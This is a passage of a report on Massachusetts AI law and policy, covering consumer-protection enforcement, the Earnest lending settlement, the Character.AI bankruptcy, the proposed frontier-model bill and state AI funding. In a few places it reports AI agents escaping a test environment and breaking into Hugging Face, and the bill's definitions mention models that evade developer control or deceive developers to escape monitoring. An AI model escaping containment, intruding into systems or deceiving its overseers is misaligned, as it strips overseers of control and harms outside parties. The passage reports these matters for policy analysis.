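# AI policy and AI safety in Massachusetts

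## How the attorney general applies existing law to AI

Massachusetts has no general statute on artificial intelligence, so the rules companies face there come mostly from older laws and the officials who enforce them. Voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, separately from the governor, so the attorney general can open a case against a company without the governor's consent. Andrea Joy Campbell has held the office since January 2023.

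Campbell relies mainly on Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade. The law lets the attorney general write regulations, investigate companies, and ask a court for an injunction and restitution for consumers. If a business knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, the attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Consumers can sue too, and a court can double or triple their damages for a knowing violation. The attorney general can also settle without suing through an assurance of discontinuance, an agreement filed in court in which a company promises to stop or change a practice.

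### The April 2024 advisory

In April 2024, Campbell's office explained how it interprets these older laws in its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection … Laws to Artificial Intelligence*. The office addressed developers, suppliers and users of AI, so the duties apply to a bank that buys a model as well as the firm that built it. The office argues that AI systems are "products" under state consumer regulations, which define the term to include services and intangible goods, and that being new or hard to explain does not exempt a system.

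Most of the duties come from Title 940 of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, the attorney general's own consumer rules:

- Section 3.02(2) covers false advertising. A supplier breaks it by claiming a function that the system does not have.
- Section 3.02(4)(d) covers systems that are defective, unusable or impractical for the advertised purpose. The office expects suppliers to make sure that a system performs as intended. It cites a 1999 ruling of the state's highest court, under which poor performance is particularly unfair when the average user cannot detect the danger.
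- Section 3.05(1) covers misrepresentation of a system's reliability, performance or safety, and is probably the duty that most AI marketing runs into. A company may not claim, without testing, that its system matches human accuracy, is free from bias, resists malicious use or complies with the law. Nor may it call a system fully automated when people do part of the work.
- The office applies the same section to deepfakes, voice clones and fraudulent chatbots, where someone fakes a person's voice or image to draw a victim into a transaction or to get personal information.
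- Sections 3.01 and 3.08(2) cover fitness for use. A system must suit its ordinary purpose, and also any specific purpose that the supplier knows the buyer has. The office's example of a breach is a system that works in a test environment and is not robust enough for the real world.

Under Section 3.16, breaking a state law that protects the public's health, safety or welfare counts as unfair or deceptive for the purposes of Chapter 93A, and breaking a federal consumer protection statute may count too. This matters because many concerns about AI fall under those other laws.

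The attorney general also applies Chapter 93H, the state's data security law, to AI. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses an AI system must safeguard the personal information in it under sections 17.03 and 17.04 of Title 201 of the state code, and must follow the statute's breach notification rules. Chapter 93H provides for enforcement through Chapter 93A.

The attorney general's office also reads Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, to cover algorithms that use discriminatory inputs and produce discriminatory results, whether or not anyone intended them. Lawyers call unintended discrimination disparate impact when a rule or model looks neutral but puts a legally protected group at a disadvantage. The office cites *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, a 2012 decision in which the state's highest court held that Chapter 151B reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in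 operation".

The last duty comes from a federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which state attorneys general can help enforce. ECOA requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate and specific reasons. A lender that used an AI model must still give those reasons and cannot simply say that the model is too opaque to explain.

The office describes the advisory as "guidance". It adds no duties or penalties to those in existing statutes and regulations, and a judge could reject any of its interpretations of the law. But it affects a company's position in a later dispute, because penalties under Chapter 93A depend on what a business knew or should have known. Since April 2024, a business that sells an untested model as "bias-free" has had a harder time claiming ignorance.

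### The Earnest settlement

Fifteen months later, Campbell's office announced its first detailed application of these ideas to a lender's models in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The lender, Earnest Operations LLC, makes and refinances private student loans and made personal loans until 2020. The office accepted the settlement "in lieu of litigation", according to its court filing, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, so some trade press reports are wrong to say that Massachusetts sued Earnest. The account of Earnest's conduct below is the office's, and Earnest denies the allegations.

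Earnest's process generally had three stages. In the first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", the company applied knockout rules, which were thresholds an applicant had to meet to stay eligible. In the third, "risk score", the company's models assessed the applicant more fully and produced a score. The company used the score to recommend whether to approve the applicant and at what interest rate, with higher scores leading to better rates.

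Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule to automatically reject non-citizens who did not have at least a green card. It applied the rule at the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application, and without considering their ability to repay. The attorney general's office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

The allegation with the broadest relevance to AI concerns the refinancing model. Until 13 September 2017, the model used the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate at which a school's borrowers default. Each applicant received a subscore based on this rate, which counted toward their total score. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be denied loans or offered worse terms.

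In a hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from Earnest, Ana and Ben each want to refinance $40,000. They earn the same salary, owe the same debts and have never missed a payment, so a lender's scorecard gives each of them 66 points. It then adds 10 points if fewer than 5% of borrowers from the applicant's school default, and nothing if more than 10% do. The default rate is 3% at Ana's school and 14% at Ben's. If the lender requires at least 70 points, it approves Ana with 76 and rejects Ben with 66 solely because of how other people from their schools repaid.

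Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants have the same finances as Ana and Ben. Of these, 40% of the Black applicants and 15% of the White applicants went to schools like Ben's, and the rest went to schools like Ana's. The lender rejects 400 Black applicants and 150 White ones, though its formula does not use race.

That would not settle the legal question, because disparate-impact liability applies to practices that have discriminatory effects and also lack a legitimate business justification (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, National Consumer Law Center). A lender would answer that school default rates help predict who repays. The dispute would then be over how much the rate improves that prediction once the lender already knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history. The Earnest filing contains no evidence on that point.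 The office alleged only that Earnest's staff had chosen variables and weights that they "hypothesized" would predict default.

Human underwriters directly caused some of the alleged problems. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation, but in practice individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. They had a five-page appendix of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even when the score indicated a higher rate. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

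The office also alleged that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate those refinancing decisions. If so, the overrides would have continued to influence lending after they ended in 2018, because a model that learns from uneven human decisions can repeat them.

Rejected applicants had little chance of noticing any of this. Earnest employees who rejected an application picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as default rate, school rank and degree type. When the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, the file went to an employee who could not see why the underwriting model had rejected the application.

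According to the attorney general's office, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, tested the effect of particular inputs, or checked its underwriters' manual decisions for fair lending concerns. The office also said that company policy required written certification to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met fair lending rules, but that the compliance officer never received any.

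### What Earnest agreed to, and what the case is worth

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to the state. Campbell may spend it on payments to consumers, but nothing in the agreement requires that, so borrowers like the invented Ben have no guaranteed share. The rest of the terms govern how the company lends:

- Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or school rank as an input in any current or future model, and it must drop the green-card knockout rule.
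- It must test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint.
- It must keep an inventory of every underwriting model, with the training algorithm, the data, the parameters, the dates of use and the test results.
- It must use interpretable models for credit underwriting and be able to check that each reason on each denial notice is accurate.
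- It must set up an internal oversight team and let staff report concerns about algorithmic bias without retaliation.
- It must review its own compliance within 180 days, fix what it finds, report to the attorney general, and then report annually for three more years.

These duties are substantial, and most of them would fit a lender with far more advanced models. But the agreement has two weaknesses. It sets no maximum gap between groups for the annual tests, and no rule on when Earnest must replace an input that widens a gap. Outsiders may also never see the results, because Earnest reports to the attorney general, who must protect the company's confidential information.

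The case is a weaker precedent than its publicity suggests. Earnest admitted nothing and no court ruled on any of the claims, so another lender could contest all of them. The filing gives no figure for the disparity, and readers cannot tell how much the default-rate input changed approval rates or how many Massachusetts applicants it affected. All the conduct for which the office gave an end date had stopped before the advisory appeared in April 2024, so the case is not evidence that the advisory changed anyone's behaviour.

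The Earnest case is also only loosely about AI as most people now use the word. The refinancing model began as what the office calls a "scorecard model", with variables and weights that people had chosen. The agreement defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as any algorithmic program or tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions, which would cover a fairly simple spreadsheet. That breadth is useful to the state because an applicant suffers the same harm whether a person or a training run chose the weights. But the case offers little guidance on harder problems, such as a model that infers race from hundreds of innocuous variables, with no single input to ban.

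The settlement shows that an attorney general can use a general consumer statute to get a company to accept testing, documentation and reporting duties, without waiting for an AI law. It is still unclear whether this would work against a company willing to go to court.

### The federal retreat on disparate impact

Part of the legal basis for the Earnest case has since changed. The office argued that the default-rate input and the green-card rule violated ECOA, and through it Chapter 93A. In 2025 Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements ECOA, still recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that expressly eliminates the test, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule took effect on 21 July. The Federal Trade Commission has also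 stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB presents its change as a clarification of what ECOA has always required. The statute's text has not changed, and *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. The federal district court in Massachusetts may be one of the courts that decide the question. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule there on 29 October 2026, Rouzer reports. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

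The CFPB's changes weaken some of Campbell's legal arguments but not all of them. A lender would now have an obvious defence against a new disparate-impact claim based only on ECOA. But her office also alleged that the default-rate input and the green-card rule were themselves unfair and deceptive under Chapter 93A, a state law that a federal agency cannot rewrite. Chapter 151B may offer another basis for a claim, though this is less certain for student loans, because *Lopez* was an employment case and the office did not rely on Chapter 151B against Earnest. The claims about inaccurate denial notices seem unaffected, since the CFPB's changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Earnest's own promises also remain in force, and "changes in regulatory guidance" can require it to test its models again.

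### Letters to Congress and to AI companies

As federal agencies pull back, Campbell has joined other states in defending their power to regulate AI. Massachusetts signed a 2025 letter, published by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, urging Congress to reject a moratorium on state AI regulation in that year's budget bill. The Senate later removed the moratorium.

Campbell also signed a September 2026 letter from 26 attorneys general calling on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists Massachusetts among the signers. They wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings from government-led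 incident investigations, and international cooperation to pace AI progress and prevent harmful superintelligence. They also asked Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal ones. These requests go well beyond consumer protection, into areas where Campbell has no specific statute to enforce. The frontier-model rules that the state Senate passed in July 2026 would give her office powers there.

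Chatbots are closer to what Chapter 93A usually covers. Campbell and three other attorneys general led a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the group asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, and for the companies to commit by 16 January 2026. The letter is not binding, but it puts the companies on notice, much as the advisory does.

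### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, one of those 13 companies, runs Character.AI, where users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Massachusetts and other states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, which meant that a buyer might acquire its users' private conversations.

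On 14 October Campbell joined a notice, backed by forty attorneys general, asking the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children and consumers in any sale (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, explains one of their main worries: Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and a new owner could reverse that. Earnest's promises, by contrast, bind its successors because they are part of a court-enforceable agreement.

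The notice had little immediate effect. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's draft contract left out all nine conditions the states had set for a sale. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed a formal objection. They wanted children's chats and other sensitive data left out of the sale, which was planned to cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names. Campbell does not appear to have joined. Massachusetts is missing from the lists of objectors in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) and in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, for Newsweek.

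The objectors seem to have won part of what they asked for. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. It said that the buyer would receive adults' accounts and chat histories but no under-18 accounts or associated data. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

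## AI bills in the legislature and the proposed rules for frontier models

Legislators have tried since 2023 to pass laws specifically about AI. State Senator Barry Finegold began with a bill that his office drafted with ChatGPT's help. It would have required companies with large generative models to register with the attorney general, assess risks regularly, get people's consent before using their data, and watermark their models' text to deter plagiarism. It would have covered models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a threshold that some models small enough to run on a phone now meet. The bill did not pass either chamber.

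Finegold then turned to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the large-scale harm they might do. That work led to Chapter 93M, the proposed Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate passed it in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House has not agreed to it and it is not law.

### How Chapter 93M took shape

In January 2025 Finegold filed S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. All three ideas had been in SB 1047, a California bill that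 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. In October 2025 the Massachusetts Senate's technology committee advanced five AI bills, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). The same month Finegold's proposal reappeared as *Senate No. 2630*, with the same title and emphasis on transparency as California's law. Under S.37, someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, whereas S.2630 mostly left that judgement to the companies and required them to explain their reasoning.

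On 16 July 2026 the Senate Ways and Means Committee put a similar text into its economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026). That text required companies to describe how they used outside assessors, but not to hire any. A week later Senator Michael Rush offered amendment 471, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which made outside audits and evaluations compulsory and added regular risk reports. The Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The final text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3228*, keeps Rush's additions almost word for word.

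### What developers would have to do

Chapter 93M covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These "frontier developers" must publish basic information with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

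Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm that builds up one user at a time, such as the harm alleged against Character.AI, falls outside the definition and remains subject to Chapter 93A.

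A large frontier developer would have these main duties under S.3228:

- **Safety framework.** The company publishes and follows a plan that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The plan must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including their ability to automate AI research.
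- **Risk reports.** At least every 180 days, the company publishes an assessment of its released models and of any internal model that is materially more capable. It must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.
- **Incident reports.** The company tells the attorney general within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of model weights counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.
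- **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company sends the attorney general a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- **Compliance audit.** Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met its other disclosure duties.
- **Independent evaluation.** At least every 120 days, an outside evaluator assesses each type of catastrophic risk from the company's models. The evaluator also reviews the latest risk report, including its redactions, and must state any disagreement with it.

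Evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models, unredacted documents and staff who can answer questions. The company could require them to work on its premises or take no copies. The evaluators would have to publish their own report within 30 days of delivering it, so the company could not hide a bad result, though it could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

Under the independence rules, an evaluator can't depend financially on the developer, and its payment can't depend on its findings. But the developer chooses the evaluator and, unless the state finds other money, pays for the evaluation. This weakens the rules, because a firm that hopes for another contract four months later has a reason to go easy. The main safeguard is disclosure. Evaluators must certify their independence to the attorney general and list their other recent work for the developer.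 The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, but wouldn't have to.

Chapter 93M would also protect whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They could report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee showed that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection would not cover an engineer who comes across a problem outside their own job, or anyone who goes to the press.

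The attorney general could sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in that category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents. The penalty section covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not failing to hire an evaluator or refusing to give one access, because Rush's amendment created those duties without changing the list of penalties. The attorney general might be able to pursue those violations through Chapter 93A, whose regulations treat breaches of some public safety laws as unfair practices.

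### A timeline for one developer

The start dates in S.3228 conflict. Section 355 makes Chapter 93M effective on 1 July 2027, but sections 346 and 347 start the audit and evaluation requirements on 1 January 2027, six months before the chapter that contains them takes effect. The timeline below follows the simplest reading, which is that nothing binds companies until July.

Suppose Governor Maura Healey signs the bill on 13 January 2027 and the act takes effect that day. Larch, an invented company with $2 billion in revenue, already has a frontier model. Larch uses the full time allowed at each step.

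| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Larch must have its safety framework online and begin reporting incidents. |
| 12 July 2027 | Larch publishes its first risk report, 180 days after the act took effect. |
| 11 August 2027 | Larch hires its first evaluator, 30 days after the risk report. |
| 30 September 2027 | The evaluator delivers its report, and has until 30 October to publish it. |
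| 1 October 2027 | Larch sends the attorney general its first summary on internal use. |
| 4 October 2027 | Larch discovers that someone has copied its model weights, and has until 19 October to report it. |
| 9 December 2027 | Larch begins a second evaluation, 120 days after hiring the first evaluator. |
| 8 January 2028 | Larch publishes its second risk report. |
| 13 January 2028 | The attorney general's plan for evaluator standards and funding is due. |
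| 7 February 2028 | Larch hires an evaluator to review the second risk report. |
| 6 June 2028 | Larch begins a fourth evaluation. |
| 30 June 2028 | Larch completes its first annual audit, if the year runs from July 2027. |

Because the 180-day and 120-day cycles are poorly matched, Larch needs an evaluation soon after each risk report and another in between, for a total of four in the first year. It would need only three if it published a risk report every 120 days. The attorney general's plan for evaluator standards also comes five months after Larch must choose its first evaluator.

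Suppose the first evaluator finds that Larch's model could help a novice build a biological weapon and that the safeguards don't work. The public, including Larch's customers and insurers, would learn about the finding, subject to redactions. But Chapter 93M would give the state no power to make Larch withdraw the model or stop training the next one. Carrying on would be a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, only if Larch had promised in its framework to pause after such a finding.

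Larch could also weaken its framework and publish a justification. The Senate's wording requires publication "not less than 30 days after" the change, which literally sets a minimum delay, though legislators presumably meant a maximum.

### Why AI companies disagree

Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project support the Senate's provisions, while Google and OpenAI oppose them. They disagree mainly over the evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the negotiating committee on 18 and 19 August to ask that Massachusetts copy Illinois instead.

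Illinois passed a law in May 2026 that requires an independent audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, so the companies agree that outsiders should check something, but they disagree about what and how often. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own safety framework. If Larch promised to test for biological risk with a short multiple-choice quiz, and then gave its model the quiz, it could pass. An evaluator under Chapter 93M would have to assess whether the model is dangerous and whether the quiz is a good test. The evaluation can therefore catch inadequate promises that the audit would miss, which seems to me the best argument for the Senate's version.

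Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rule, because it already publishes risk reports and would have to change less than some rivals. That interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

OpenAI's case rests partly on the need for consistent rules across states. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposed safeguards as potentially the strictest of any state. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Much of Chapter 93M would add little confusion, because a company could write one framework that satisfies several states. The objection is stronger for outside audits and evaluations. Chapter 93M lets a company meet its incident-reporting duties by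 following equivalent federal rules, but it has no similar provision for an audit or evaluation done for another state.

A second objection is that too few qualified evaluators exist. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued in Illinois that audits were premature without certified auditors or settled methods. NYU Stern calls that argument weak. It is stronger in Massachusetts, where evaluators would need deeper technical skills, would conduct evaluations several times a year, and would start before the state had published its standards. But few firms will train evaluators until someone has to hire them. A later start date for evaluations would solve much of the problem.

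Cost is a poor reason for companies of this size to object. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI services to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Four evaluations at that price would cost $1.6 million, or about 0.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Staff would add to the cost, and a routine evaluation may need more or less computing than an incident investigation, but the total would have to be many times higher to become a serious burden.

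### Healey and the federal government

Healey called for federal AI rules in September 2026, but she might still sign Chapter 93M, since a governor can prefer a national law and accept a state one in the meantime. Finegold takes roughly that view. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that he said at an Axios event, held in front of Anthropic's logo, that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards.

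The federal government could still interfere with Massachusetts's proposed rules. After the U.S. Senate dropped the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Massachusetts could enact Chapter 93M and enforce it unless Congress or a court intervened.

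### Where the bill stands

The House passed its economic development bill 148–2 on 8 July without any frontier AI rules. Representative Mark Cusack had proposed adding a version of Chapter 93M in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, but the House's text did not include it. On 30 July the two chambers appointed a conference committee of six legislators to negotiate a compromise, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Finegold, who supports the provisions, is one of the three senators on the committee.

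The AI rules are a small part of the negotiation. The Senate bill authorises $575 million and has 365 policy sections, by the count in the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). One of those sections would change a tax rebate law that voters approved. The AI rules could be dropped because the House dislikes them or in exchange for something else, or the whole bill could fail over an unrelated dispute. Negotiators could also keep the disclosure rules and drop the outside checks. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its frontier AI bill, but NYU Stern reports that it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

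New rules let legislators hold formal sessions on conference bills after the old deadline of 31 July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). But the bill was still in talks on 3 December. Mendelsohn reports that Representative Aaron Michlewitz, one of the House negotiators, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills in conference, while Senator Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. If the chambers have not agreed by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill dies and Finegold would have to start again.

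### Deepfakes, chatbots and data privacy

Massachusetts does have a law on sexual deepfakes. In June 2024 Healey signed *An Act to prevent abuse and exploitation*, which made it a crime to share explicit images of people without their consent in order to harm them. The law also covers computer-generated images that a reasonable person would think are real.

The House was still trying to create rules on election deepfakes in February 2026, when it passed two bills and sent them to the Senate. One would require disclosure of AI-generated media in political advertising, and the other would restrict deceptive election content. H.5100 of 2024, which at least one website lists as a political deepfake law, was that year's economic development act, chapter 238 of the Acts of 2024.

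The Senate's economic development bill also contains a short chatbot rule, Chapter 93N, which would require any business that deploys a chatbot to tell users clearly that they are not talking to a human. The rule has no size threshold, and breaking it would violate Chapter 93A. Like Chapter 93M, it depends on the conference committee.

Chapter 93H, the state's data security law, does little to limit what data companies collect. In September 2025, the Senate voted unanimously for the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act, which would restrict data collection and ban the sale of sensitive data. The House had not passed it by February 2026. Such a law would probably have given Campbell a stronger basis for objecting to the sale of Character.AI's chat histories.

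## How state and city governments fund, use and limit AI

While the legislature negotiates over frontier models, Governor Healey's administration has been promoting AI. Since 2024 it has set up a task force, started a grant programme and bought ChatGPT for state employees. The strictest limits on government use of AI are older and came mostly from cities, which began banning facial recognition in 2019.

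### The task force

Healey announced the AI Strategic Task Force on 14 February 2024. The executive order, reproduced in AGORA's *Massachusetts EO 629 (AI Strategic Task Force)* (2024), gave it five objectives: look for ways to work with leading industries, recommend public investment and support for startups, promote AI jobs and training, recommend policies for responsible use, and find uses for AI in state agencies. Only the objective on responsible use dealt directly with harms such as bias and loss of privacy. News From The States' *As state leans in on artificial intelligence* describes the order as making "only glancing references" to risks.

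The membership had a similar emphasis. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Governor Healey Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Task Force* (2024) lists 26 members. At least ten worked for companies or investment firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Fidelity and Vertex. Most of the others came from universities, health care and government. Organised labour had one seat, held by Chrissy Lynch of the AFL-CIO. Nobody came from the attorney general's office or a consumer or civil liberties group.

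The task force consulted nearly 250 people over nine months and reported at the end of 2024. Its members were not unanimous, but their main recommendation was a state AI Hub, described in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts AI Hub*. The Hub would give researchers and businesses access to computing power, fund research, support startups, help smaller firms adopt AI and train workers. It would also run a "Data Commons", where organisations could share datasets and set conditions on their use. On regulation, the task force recommended little more than continued talks with state and federal lawmakers.

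The task force's clearest evidence of a problem was that Massachusetts kept only about 40% of its AI graduates, while California, New York and Texas kept about 80%. Massachusetts produced more than 6,500 graduates in AI-related fields in 2022, the most per capita of any state. At an 80% rate, roughly 2,600 more of them would stay. The comparison with other states may be a little unfair, since universities like MIT and Harvard attract many students who never planned to settle in Massachusetts.

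### Where the money goes

Healey asked the legislature for $100 million for the Hub and got it. Legislators set the money aside in a $4 billion economic development law in November 2024, and Healey put the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative, an existing quasi-public agency, in charge, as Pressman (2024), in *State looks to spend $100 million on race to smarter AI*, reports. But the law only authorises the spending, and the administration still has to decide when to use it and on what. The main grants announced so far are much smaller than the total:

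- **Computing.** The Massachusetts AI Hub (2025) announced $31 million for shared AI computers at the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC) in Holyoke.
- **Applied AI projects, 2025.** Seven projects received about $2.9 million, for purposes such as wildfire response, children's health care and recycling. Industry and academic partners added more than $950,000.
- **Applied AI projects, 2026.** Five more projects won nearly $3.3 million, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner hosts Mass AI Hub grant award celebration*. Boston University is using a language model to track disease outbreaks, and a Harvard team will build video models that help industrial robots learn from demonstrations. The other projects concern flood prediction, workers' skills and coordinating sensors.

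These awards total about $37 million, a little over a third of the $100 million, and recipients may take years to spend the money. The state also gave $1.9 million to LabCentral, a biotech startup centre in Cambridge, partly for an AI programme. All five of the 2026 projects apply AI to a particular problem, and none is mainly about making AI systems safer.

### The computing centre in Holyoke

MGHPCC is a nonprofit data centre in Holyoke that opened in 2012. It provides space, power, cooling and fast network connections for research computers. Its members are Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale. Brown University's *Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research* (2026) says that Brown will start moving its research computers there in early 2027 and that the move should take about five years.

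The state grant pays for a new shared system there, the Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources (AICR). Startups and colleges that could not afford their own equipment will be able to use it. At least 40% of the computing time must go to startups, entrepreneurs and institutions outside the six member universities, such as other colleges and nonprofits, according to the Massachusetts AI Hub's *Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources*.

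That leaves up to 60% for the member universities, which seems reasonable because they have agreed to match the state's $31 million and also fund the centre's running costs. The Massachusetts AI Hub expects total investment to exceed $120 million by 2030. The state grant and the universities' match come to $62 million, so roughly half of the expected investment depends on later rounds of funding.

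AICR will have hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. This is a lot for a state project but few by the standards of leading AI companies. If it had 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, it would perform 4.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take about seven years to reach Chapter 93M's threshold of 10^26 operations. The system is much better suited to adapting existing models or training small specialised ones than to building a rival to ChatGPT.

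The project is behind schedule. MGHPCC's *AI Compute Resource Infrastructure RFP Announced* (2025) set out plans for three systems to enter early operation by August 2025, January 2027 and August 2028. The state did not announce the first system's suppliers until December 2025. At that point, MIT's research computing office, ORCD, expected the chips in spring 2026. MGHPCC formally introduced the shared system on its website on 29 September 2026, more than a year after the original target. It now describes AICR as a platform that provides computing to researchers, startups and public bodies, but gives no figures on how many use it.

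### Is the strategy keeping companies in the state?

Ryan reports that Healey is still trying to stop startup talent from leaving. In one well-known example, four MIT students founded Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, and then built the company in San Francisco. Liquid AI, which came out of an MIT laboratory, set up in Cambridge. Both companies predate the AI Hub, so their locations are weak evidence of whether the Hub works.

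It is also too early to judge the Hub's efforts. Its startup accelerator with IBM and the software company Red Hat was only taking its first cohort in May 2026. Cheap computing should help a young company run its first experiments, but founders also move to be near investors, customers and experienced staff, and a data centre in Holyoke does little to bring them to Massachusetts. A fair test would be whether the startups that use AICR are still in the state a few years later, and whether the share of AI graduates who stay rises above 40%.

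### ChatGPT for state employees

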